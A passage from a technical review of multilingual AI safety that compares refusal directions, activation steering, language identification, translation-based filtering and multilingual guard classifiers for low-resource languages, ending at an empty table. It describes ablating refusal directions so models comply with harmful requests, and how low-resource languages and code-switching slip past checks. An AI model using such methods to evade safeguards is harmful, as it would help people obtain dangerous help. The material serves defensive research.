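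Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. When they removed it at the most effective layer, refusals of harmful prompts in those languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. They then used the same direction, without adjusting it, to score prompts in the other 13 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all. The models' activations therefore distinguished harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where the models seldom refused.

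Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the refusal direction restored many of the missing refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it.

An invented example shows how a model can register harm and still fail to refuse. Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a score above 4.5, and five harmful and five harmless prompts receive these scores:

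| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Low-resource language | 2.5, 3.5, 3.8, 4.2, 6 | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 |

In English, the model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. In the low-resource language, it refuses only the prompt that scores 6, so its recall is 20%. But the harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.96. Lowering the threshold to 3.25 would raise recall to 80% without any false alarms. Real models have no explicit threshold, but the experiments with adding the direction suggest that they behave somewhat as if they did.

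Machine translation may account for part of the shift, even though Zhang and colleagues found little effect on average with native translators.

The test was also fairly easy. The harmful prompts came from sets designed to provoke refusals, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two groups differ in subject and style as well as in harm, so some of the separation may reflect those differences. Harmless questions that look dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

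### Recalibrating with a few examples

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones often improved classification noticeably. With so few examples, adjusting the threshold on the existing direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language.

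The full repair uses a classifier that combines a prompt's positions along the separate harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages into one score. The classifier was trained on high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. If it flags a prompt, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to push the model towards refusing. Otherwise, the system removes the direction, which makes a mistaken refusal less likely. The model's weights stay the same, and answers took only 0.7% to 2.2% longer to generate.

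The researchers measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the refusal rate for harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero. The table shows average selectivity across the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
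| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Average selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, was 54.5 points. Two earlier methods that also steer activations, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 points with the same data. AdaSteer scored so low because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

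After the repair, the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts. Without target-language examples, Llama did worse with the repair than without it. Even with those examples, Qwen refused only 32% of harmful prompts in Amharic. The classifier had flagged 84% of those prompts, so most of the failures came after it had detected the harm. By contrast, 94% of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed.

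Qwen may be unable to write a proper refusal in Amharic. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers who assessed its output reported severe corruption of the Amharic script. An operator could avoid this problem by using the same classifier as an input check that blocks flagged prompts outright. This would stop 84% of the harmful Amharic prompts without relying on the model to refuse, but it would also block any harmless prompts the classifier flagged.

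The classifier also worked on prompts from two other sources, MultiJail and IndoSafety. IndoSafety is a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages, including some written locally. Aziz and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed. The best classifiers for Gemma reached 0.93 on MultiJail and 0.90 on IndoSafety, while those for Llama reached 0.77 and 0.71. With equal numbers of target-language examples, the method was competitive with OmniGuard, a larger detector that reads activations.

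*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* similarly reports that the models' refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. It also reports that imposing the English refusal direction on the activations restores the mechanism without retraining.

### Do languages share a refusal direction?

A direction computed from high-resource languages can help in Amharic only if the model handles refusal similarly in Amharic and those languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used nearly the same formula but kept only harmful prompts that the model already tended to refuse, so they call the result a refusal direction.

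Removing the English refusal direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, and compliance usually approached or passed 90%. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, except for Yoruba's. Yoruba was also the only language in which all three main models complied with most harmful requests before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

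Wang and colleagues concluded that languages share a refusal mechanism and that the weakness lies in recognising harm. In their data, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. Aziz and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, and the difference between the two teams' measurements supports their view. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. These distances are calculated across thousands of dimensions, and two groups can overlap in most of them but still separate well along one.

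The silhouette score was also a poor predictor of refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), which suggests better separation in Yoruba. Yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The next table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

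| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99.1% | 43% |

The few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik thus depended on the English direction too, and adding it restored many of the missing ones. But directions computed from these two languages did not reliably control refusals in any language, including their own. Removing the Bashkir direction changed compliance in English only from 5% to 6%. The model rarely refused in Bashkir and Tajik, so there may have been too few refusals to compute a good direction. At the layer used in the experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, though the two became more similar at later layers.

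### The four African languages in LoDNA

Oppong and colleagues see much less transfer from English. They created LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with two versions of each question. One is a literal translation corrected by native speakers, and the other is a rewording that sounds more natural locally. They compared activations at layer 16 of three models and calculated a retained component:

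retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

r_en is the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in English, and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. The formula gives the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in that language as a percentage of the English gap. In the invented example, the gap is 2.7 in the low-resource language and 5 in English, so the retained component is 54%. The table gives the results for the literal translations.

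| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10%. Local wording made little difference, and the harmful-minus-harmless directions for the two versions were nearly identical. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages.

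They also estimated how likely the models were to produce a phrase from a list of standard refusals, and the average was about 1%. This probably understates the refusal rate, because a model can also refuse in words that are not on the list. For Swahili the estimate was 0.2%, whereas Aziz and colleagues, using different prompts, found that Qwen refused 23% of harmful Swahili prompts and Llama 39%.

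One study can find a small retained component while the other finds a high AUC, because the retained component measures the size of the gap between the averages, while AUC also depends on how much scores vary within each group. Suppose the gap is 5 in English and 0.4 in Twi, so the retained component is 8%. If the Twi scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUC is 0.92. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.56.

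The negative values are harder to reconcile because they mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The studies overlap on Amharic and Swahili, each tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The retained component was negative in three of these four combinations of language and model, yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance in all three.

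The most likely reason is that the two studies chose their harmless prompts differently. Aziz and colleagues translated the same prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues used different collections for English and the African languages, and took the Twi prompts from a set of translated texts, so their comparison between languages mixes differences in harm with differences in subject and style. Oppong and colleagues also used layer 16 for all three models, while Aziz and colleagues found that removing the direction had the most effect at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen.

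Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not alter the activations to see whether refusals changed. Aziz and colleagues, who claim that the models register harm in low-resource languages, did alter them, and many refusals returned. LoDNA is therefore weak evidence against their claim.

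## Identifying the language and translating the prompt into English

An operator who rents a commercial model can translate each prompt into English and run it through an English safety classifier, which developers have the most data to train, even though the operator cannot read the model's activations. How well this works depends on language identification and translation, which are least reliable in low-resource languages.

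A prompt in isiZulu goes through five steps:

1. The system normalises the text, for example by removing stray spaces and symbols.
2. Language identification software guesses the language.
3. A router sends English text straight to the classifier and everything else to the translator, unless the operator blocks the language outright.
4. The translator writes an English version.
5. The classifier scores the English version.

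The classifier cannot recover a meaning that an earlier step has lost.

### How software identifies a language

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on normalised text. Lower-casing each text, removing digits and symbols, and collapsing repeated spaces made the identifiers more robust to unusual input. A safety check should use the normalised copy only for identification, because the translator needs the punctuation and the classifier may need the digits.

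Most identifiers with wide coverage work from fragments of words. GlotLID, which Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) describe in *GlotLID*, breaks a text into words and into sequences of two to five characters. The isiZulu word *ngiyabonga* ("thank you") yields *ng*, *gi*, *ngi*, *giya* and so on. During training, the software learns a list of 256 numbers for each fragment. It averages the lists for all the fragments in a text to get a single list, h, and computes a probability for each language ℓ:

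P(ℓ | text) = exp(w_ℓ · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

Here w_ℓ is a list of weights for language ℓ, and the sum runs over all the languages the identifier supports. GlotLID picks the language with the highest probability. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, it returns "undetermined".

The first version covered 1,665 languages, and *ConLID* (2025) reports that a later one covers 2,102. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested version 4 on six kinds of text. The table gives its average F1 score (0 to 100) on each kind, counting only the languages it covers.

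| Test set | Kind of text | Languages covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | professional translations of encyclopedia-style text | 204 | 96.5 |
| Bibles | religious text | 927 | 93.0 |
| SmolSent | professional translations of web sentences | 67 | 91.4 |
| Social media | posts | 62 | 85.8 |
| UDHR | the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 366 | 84.4 |
| CommonLID | lines from web pages, labelled mostly by native speakers | 96 | 68.6 |

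The Bible score overstates GlotLID's performance, because Bible text supplies most or all of its training data for many small languages. The drop from 96.5 to 68.6 better indicates how it performs on messy text. Including the 13 CommonLID languages that GlotLID does not cover, each of which scores zero, lowers the average to 60.4.

None of the six sets consists of chatbot prompts, which may be easier or harder to identify than web lines. CommonLID's lines contain menu text and other clutter that prompts lack, but they average 215 characters, and the researchers removed any line shorter than ten characters. The researchers also used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find the texts, so the set contains little text that no identifier recognises.

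Large language models were no better at identifying languages. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5 for 76 widely supported languages. For African languages it scored 66.6 against 90.6, while using far more computation.

### Where identification fails

Short texts contain few fragments, and related languages share many of them. *Ngiyabonga* is also the siSwati word for "thank you", so the word alone doesn't show which language the writer was using. Similarly, the phrase *Otec matka syn* ("father mother son") is both Czech and Slovak. According to its documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the identifier langdetect gives the phrase 57% for Slovak, 29% for Polish and 13% for Czech.

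Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) examined such errors in *OpenLID-v3*, a paper on their identifier for 194 languages. In Norwegian web text, many mistakes involved personal names, dates and foreign words, which reveal little about the language of the surrounding text. For Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, their identifier and GlotLID disagreed about every Twitter user in one test set.

Language identifiers can fail to recognise a language in an unfamiliar script. The previous version of OpenLID was trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also write it in Latin script. It recognised none of the Latin-script Serbian in three test sets, labelling it Bosnian or Croatian. After Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script training data, the new version still identified only 31% of the Serbian Twitter users and 54% of the Serbian parliamentary sentences.

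Romanised spelling, in which people type a language such as Amharic or Hindi in Latin letters, should cause the same problem. GlotLID's developers kept only training sentences in the script that reference databases list for each language, which probably removed much romanised text. Amharic in Latin letters shares no character sequences with Amharic in its own script, so an identifier trained only on Amharic script has no basis for recognising the romanised form.

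Some of these errors don't matter to a safety check. If the router mistakes Serbian for Croatian, the prompt still goes to the translator, which will probably translate it adequately. Mistaking another language for English is more serious, because the prompt then skips translation and goes to an English classifier, which cannot classify it reliably. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had this problem when they used the identifier langid.py to remove stray English from their data. It mistook so many lines of Nigerian Pidgin, Scots Gaelic, Irish, Southern Sotho and Shona for English that they had to exempt those languages from the filter.

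Code-switching makes this error more likely. GlotLID averages over all the fragments in a text, so a prompt with eight English words and two isiZulu words will look mostly English. If the two isiZulu words name the harmful act, the router sends the classifier a sentence whose most important words are still in isiZulu. No single label can be right for such text. CommonLID's human annotators found lines with no dominant language, and the dataset keeps several copies of each with different labels.

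An operator could avoid having to decide which prompts to translate by translating all of them, including those that seem to be English. This takes more computing time and exposes English speakers to translation errors too. The operator could also classify both the original and the translation, and flag the prompt if either looks harmful. This would miss fewer harmful prompts but produce false alarms from both classifications.

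### Blocking unsupported languages

The simplest policy is to accept only languages that the check handles well. If it worked perfectly, it would stop attackers from using low-resource languages to get past the check. It would also shut out people who cannot write in an accepted language, while an attacker who knows English could switch to another method.

The policy would also let some unsupported languages in. An identifier can only choose among the languages it covers, so it tends to label any other language as a related one. Fedorova and colleagues found an example in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The older OpenLID labelled 31% of the "Occitan" samples as Ligurian. Four of the seven translations turned out to be in Francoprovençal, which OpenLID did not cover. If an operator accepted Ligurian and blocked unknown languages, Francoprovençal would get through.

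A confidence threshold catches some of these cases, but it also leaves some genuine speakers' text unlabelled. Kargaran and colleagues considered a threshold of 0.7 for GlotLID and similar identifiers but rejected it because far fewer texts received any label. OpenLID-v3 has a label for text that is not language, such as computer code. In the parliamentary data, it often applied that label to colloquial speech with long run-on sentences and little punctuation, which is similar to how many people type to a chatbot.

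When a filter blocks a rare language, most of the prompts it blocks can be in other languages. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in isiXhosa, and the identifier recognises all of these but also labels 0.1% of other prompts as isiXhosa. In a million prompts, it correctly labels 100 and mislabels about 1,000, so about ten out of eleven blocked prompts are in another language. Precision can be this low in practice. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier identifier with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data, but its median precision was 5% when its developers used it to collect web text by language.

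An uncertain language label may justify handling a prompt more carefully, but it is a poor reason to refuse it. The operator could instead send the prompt to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some flagged requests.

### X-Guard, a full pipeline for 132 languages

Upadhayay and Behzadan built X-Guard's language router on langdetect. The router splits a prompt into sentences, or into groups of words where necessary, and identifies the language of each piece. It then joins neighbouring pieces in the same language, sending English text to the classifier and other text to the translator, which handles each part separately. Mixing languages therefore changes how X-Guard handles a prompt, but does not count as evidence of an attack.

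Langdetect can identify only 55 languages, fewer than half of the 132 that X-Guard is meant to cover. The missing ones include isiZulu, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The router has to label prompts in these languages as another language, which does little harm unless the label is "English". In an example from the preprint, Upadhayay and Behzadan show it labelling Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, as Hindi. Langdetect can also return different answers for the same short text on different runs, so a resent prompt may be routed differently.

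The translator is a version of mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models are trained on little harmful text and may therefore translate it badly. They took about 39,000 answers that language models had written to prompts from two safety test sets, used Google's software to translate them into 132 languages, and fine-tuned mBART-50 to translate them back into English.

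They measured the improvement with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100. For languages that mBART-50 already covered, the average rose from 22.6 to 39.7. For the new languages, it rose from 3.6 to 19.1, still below the first group's starting average.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters. It was trained on about 100,000 texts labelled by five automated judges, and a text was labelled unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. The classifier writes a few sentences assessing each text before labelling it.

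To test the whole pipeline, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 model-written texts into the 132 languages.

| | English | 132 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall on unsafe texts | 96% | 65% |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 1% | 23% |

In languages other than English, X-Guard misses a third of the unsafe texts and flags almost a quarter of the safe ones. That false-positive rate is too high for a live service, and Upadhayay and Behzadan call X-Guard more of a proof of concept.

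The scores behind the average vary widely between languages. About 55% of the test texts were unsafe, so a program that labeled every text unsafe would score about 55%.

| Language | Accuracy | Did mBART-50 already cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | yes |
| Turkish | 83.6% | yes |
| Sinhala | 78.1% | yes |
| Burmese | 76.9% | yes |
| isiXhosa | 72.6% | yes |
| Swahili | 72.4% | yes |
| French | 70.4% | yes |
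| isiZulu | 70.2% | no |
| Guarani | 66.2% | no |
| Amharic | 65.7% | no |
| Scots Gaelic | 62.1% | no |
| Hmong | 59.4% | no |
| Yoruba | 59.2% | no |
| Hausa | 57.9% | no |
| Twi | 56.1% | no |
| Yiddish | 50.6% | no |

The amount of text available for a language only partly explains these results. X-Guard did better in Sinhala and Burmese than in French. Whether the translator already covered a language seems to matter more, although Corsican, which is close to Italian, reached 80.2% without prior coverage. In the four languages that Yong and colleagues used against GPT-4, accuracy ranged from 59.4% in Hmong to 70.2% in isiZulu. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

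Results with real prompts could well be worse. The test texts were model-written answers, which may state the harm more explicitly than a user's question would. The translator was also trained on output from Google's software, which produced the test translations. It is therefore better suited to prompts that an attacker translates with the same software than to a native speaker's slang, which the researchers list among the system's weaknesses. The researchers did not compare the jury's labels with human judgements.

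They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that reads several languages directly. The larger version of Llama Guard was more accurate in French, Italian and Spanish, while X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai. None of these languages is low-resource under the Common Crawl cutoffs, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better for languages with little text.

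A separate test used 100 prompts that each combined questions in several languages. Half of the prompts included a harmful question among harmless ones. X-Guard classified 83% of the prompts correctly, against 62% for Llama Guard 3. In the published example, the translator merged two harmless Maithili questions into one meaningless sentence, but it translated the harmful Vietnamese question correctly, and the classifier flagged the prompt. The classifier might have missed the harmful question if it had been in Maithili. The prompts also switched languages between questions rather than within a sentence, which makes the languages easier for a router to separate.

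### Translation compared with direct classification

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared the two approaches more systematically. They used datasets in 17 languages, mostly social media posts and comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. For each language, they compared the best combination of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that reads the original text.

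A direct classifier's performance depends on its training data. An "in-distribution" classifier was trained on data from the same source as the test, and an "out-of-distribution" classifier was trained on other data. Developers working in a low-resource language usually have only an out-of-distribution classifier, because nobody has labelled suitable data. Translation had a higher AUC than the out-of-distribution classifier in 13 of the 16 languages that had one, and a higher AUC than the in-distribution classifier in three of seven.

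The AUC figures for a selection of the languages show that the 13 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The second column gives the number of documents for each language in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text. Bell and colleagues used this count as a measure of resources.

| Language | Documents (millions) | Best direct classifier, out-of-distribution | Best translation pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
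| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic (Levantine posts) | 57.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

In Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada, translation does better than the other method, but its AUC is still below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so an operator could use neither. The data for these four languages and Hindi all come from a single dataset of Indian-language comments, so the problem may be the dataset or its labels rather than the languages. Excluding the languages in which both methods fell below chance, translation won in nine of the remaining ten, but none of the ten is low-resource.

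Amharic is the exception among the languages with little data. It has the fewest documents of the 17 (280,000), but its best translation pipeline scored 0.99, while a classifier trained on the same Amharic dataset scored 0.88. No out-of-distribution classifier was available for comparison.

Bell and colleagues also found that, with one fixed classifier on each side, translation helped less in languages with less web text. This held for all four translators they tried. Translation also helped less where its quality was poorer. The trend makes sense, but the comparison by amount of text covers only 12 languages, six of which had an AUC below 0.5 in the main test. X-Guard's results by language are better evidence that weak translation is what hurts the check.

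The researchers asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B to label the texts, with and without translation. In six of the seven languages with the least text, it was less accurate than a conventional classifier working on translations.

All of these results concern toxicity, meaning insults, abuse and hate. A polite question about making a poison contains nothing that a toxicity classifier is trained to detect, and an insulting joke may ask for nothing dangerous. Translation also affects toxic text and dangerous requests differently. A slur may have no English equivalent, while a dangerous request may depend on one technical term, like the hot-wiring prompt that lost its meaning in Bengali. Bell and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to try translation as a baseline, but their scores do not predict its recall on jailbreaks.

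### Translators that refuse

A safety-trained language model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt. The classifier then receives the English refusal instead of a translation and labels it harmless. Unless the system detects the refusal, it passes the original prompt to the target model. The most blatantly harmful prompts are the most likely to get through this way.

Bell and colleagues saw such refusals from Llama 3.1 8B. They were most common in Thai, at most a few per cent in languages such as Spanish and German, and a fraction of a per cent in Amharic, Tamil and Telugu. This fits the finding that small open models refuse less in low-resource languages. The problem could therefore spread to more languages as translators get better at recognising harm. Requests for dangerous instructions may also cause more refusals than rude posts do.

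Fine-tuning the model on translation tasks lowered the refusal rate in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the refused texts in five languages, and the fine-tuned model had translated every one. Detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but fine-tuning could make it worse in low-resource languages. Dedicated translation models such as mBART-50 avoid refusals because they have no safety training, though they may translate less well.

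The operator can also treat a refusal as a warning and flag the prompt. This uses few resources, but it requires software that recognises refusals. The detector that Bell and colleagues used was right about all the Thai and German cases that annotators checked, but only 40% of the Arabic ones.

### The recall of the whole pipeline

The effect of translation errors on the check can be written as a formula. Let q be the probability that a translation keeps the harmful meaning of a prompt. Let c1 be the classifier's recall on faithful translations and c0 its recall on damaged ones. A harmful prompt can be caught after a faithful translation, with probability q·c1, or after a damaged one, with probability (1 − q)·c0. The two cases exclude each other, so the probabilities add up:

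recall = q·c1 + (1 − q)·c0

If q = 0.6, c1 = 0.9 and c0 = 0.2, the recall is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, even though the classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts in good English. The next table shows the effect of different improvements.

| | q | c1 | c0 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Perfect classifier for faithful translations | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Better translator | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
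| Flag every damaged translation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

With this translator, even a perfect English classifier would raise recall by only six points. The last row looks best, but it is effectively a blocking policy. The same formula gives the false-positive rate if c1 and c0 stand for the shares of harmless prompts flagged. If the system flags 1% of harmless prompts after a faithful translation and all of them after a damaged one, its false-positive rate is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1, or about 41%.

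X-Guard's results allow a rough estimate of q. Suppose that faithful translations behave like the English originals, with 96% of unsafe texts and 1% of safe ones flagged. Suppose also that damage wipes out the meaning completely, so that the classifier flags damaged texts at the same rate c0 whether they began as safe or unsafe. The rates for the other 132 languages then give two equations:

0.65 = 0.96q + (1 − q)·c0

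0.23 = 0.01q + (1 − q)·c0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.42 = 0.95q, so q is about 0.44 and c0 is about 0.40. On these assumptions, fewer than half of the texts still had their original meaning when they reached the classifier.

In practice, translation often destroys only part of the signal, so the estimate measures how much survives rather than how many translations are good. In one of Upadhayay and Behzadan's examples, a Maithili speaker asks how to burn down a government office. The translation adds the Gaza Strip and a family's relocation, but it keeps the idea of deliberately damaging a building, and the classifier flags it.

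### When the target model understands more than the translator

Recall counts every missed prompt equally, but a prompt missed because the translator garbled it does harm only if the target model interprets it correctly and answers. If the target model handles the prompt as badly as the translator did, the user probably gets a useless reply.

With the illustrative numbers above, the translator renders 60 of 100 harmful prompts faithfully, and the classifier misses 6 of them. The translator mistranslates the other 40, and the classifier misses 32 of those, so 38 prompts in total reach the target model.

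Suppose the target model is weak in the language and understands 50 of the 60 prompts that the translator handled well, but none of the 40 that it damaged. If the classifier's misses are spread evenly within each group, the model understands only 5 of the 38 prompts that get through. If the operator replaces it with a stronger model that understands all 60 and also 30 of the damaged 40, the new model understands 30 of the prompts that get through (6 from the first group and 24 from the second). The check's recall is 0.62 in both cases, but the number of prompts that could produce a harmful answer rises from 5 to 30.

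An operator can therefore weaken the protection by upgrading the target model, even if the check stays the same. X-Guard has 3.7 billion parameters, 3 billion of them in the classifier, so its translator is much smaller than a leading chatbot's model. A newer target model that understands Hmong better than GPT-4 did in 2023 would give usable answers to more of the prompts that the translator gets wrong. Attackers will make this worse by keeping to the languages and wordings that work.

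To close the gap, the operator needs a translator that understands each language at least as well as the target model does. The target model could translate prompts itself, but it may refuse, and each prompt would cost more to process. Alternatively, the operator could give the target model only the English translation, so that the model could understand no more of the prompt than the translation conveyed. Speakers of low-resource languages would then get worse answers, because the model would also receive any mistranslations of their harmless questions.

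## Safety classifiers trained on many languages

A multilingual guard model classifies an isiZulu prompt directly, without a translation step that could garble it. Its training data still introduces translation errors, because developers mostly make that data by translating English examples. These guards catch many harmful prompts in languages that their safety training did not include. It is much less clear how often they block harmless prompts in those languages, because many of the test sets contain no harmless prompts.

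### How a guard model learns to label prompts

Developers start with a language model that has already learned from text in many languages. They give it prompts with the label "safe" or "unsafe" and adjust its weights until its own labels match. In the simplest design, an encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't write any) turns a prompt x into a list of numbers h(x), and a small final layer turns that list into a probability:

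P(unsafe | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Training reduces the loss, −log P(correct label), averaged over all examples. The loss for a harmful prompt is 0.11 if the guard gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe and 2.3 if it gives 10%, so confident mistakes change the model most. Other guards are chat models retrained to write the label as text.

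Cross-lingual transfer depends on h. If the encoder represents a Sindhi request almost as it represents the Hindi translation, weights learned from Hindi will give both nearly the same score. Suppose w · h + b is 2 for the Hindi version, a probability of 88%, and 0.5 for the Sindhi version, a probability of 62%. An operator who flags everything above 50% catches both, but one who sets the threshold at 80% to limit false alarms misses the Sindhi request. The harmfulness scores inside small open models shift in the same way.

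### Translated English as training data

Hardly anyone has collected and labelled harmful prompts in low-resource languages. A developer can instead translate an English safety dataset and copy the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that even the classifiers covering the most languages rely heavily on data machine-translated from English.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million came from machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. GPT-4o labelled the other 0.43 million, which came from logs of real chatbot conversations in many languages. For each language other than English, three people checked each of 50 translated texts. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority labels for the English text and its translation nearly always matched (0.94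 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less with one another about whether a given text was harmful (0.46), so disagreement about harm is a bigger problem in these languages than translation.

None of the 17 languages is low-resource under the Common Crawl cutoffs. Kumar and colleagues write that they could not extend their method to low-resource languages because the models it relies on are not good enough in those languages.

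When a translation changes a prompt's meaning, the label copied from the original can be wrong. If the mistranslated Bengali request about warming up a car kept its "unsafe" label in a training set, the guard would learn to treat a harmless request as unsafe. Yet when Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from their data, one of their models got worse on most tests while another improved. They suspect that the noisy translations resembled the noisy text in some of the test sets.

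Translating only the harmful examples causes a different error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an early version of HaloGuard, a guard from the vendor Astroware AI, was trained this way and learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". For the released version, the developers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, using similar words, and translated both from English into 46 other languages.

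The developers had the most trouble with African languages. One translation model fell into repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. A second model, which checked whether translations kept the harmful intent of the original, rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations into these languages were checked less than the others even though they were the least reliable.

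### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

CREST relies on transfer more than any other guard here. Bansal and Mishra, of the AI security vendor Repello AI, wanted to cover 100 languages without making safety data for most of them. They used XLM-R, an encoder pre-trained on text in 100 languages, and identified which languages it encodes similarly.

They first translated the MultiJail requests into all 100 languages. They ran each translation through XLM-R and averaged the output over its tokens to get one list of numbers, e. For each language ℓ, they then averaged over its N requests:

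μ_ℓ = (1/N) × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N)

Because the requests are the same in every language, differences between the averages mostly reflect the language rather than the subject. K-means, a standard grouping method, sorted the averages into eight clusters. It places eight centre points, assigns each language to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its languages, and repeats until nothing changes.

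Some clusters look like language families, but Georgian, Armenian and Turkish share a cluster with Arabic, and Esperanto is grouped with Filipino, Indonesian and Javanese. The choice of eight clusters is also hard to follow. Bansal and Mishra say that eight gave the maximum inertia, but K-means tries to minimise inertia, which measures how far the languages lie from their cluster centres.

CREST selects one to three high-resource languages from each language cluster, 13 in total. It translates the 30,000 training examples of Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with human labels, into the other 12 languages and trains two models, CREST-Base (279 million parameters) and CREST-Large (560 million). Only CREST-Base is public.

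The next table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for English and the 11 low-resource languages that Bansal and Mishra held out of the safety training. The averages cover six test sets. The last column covers JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Language | Training languages in its cluster | CREST-Base, average | CREST-Large, average | CREST-Large, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
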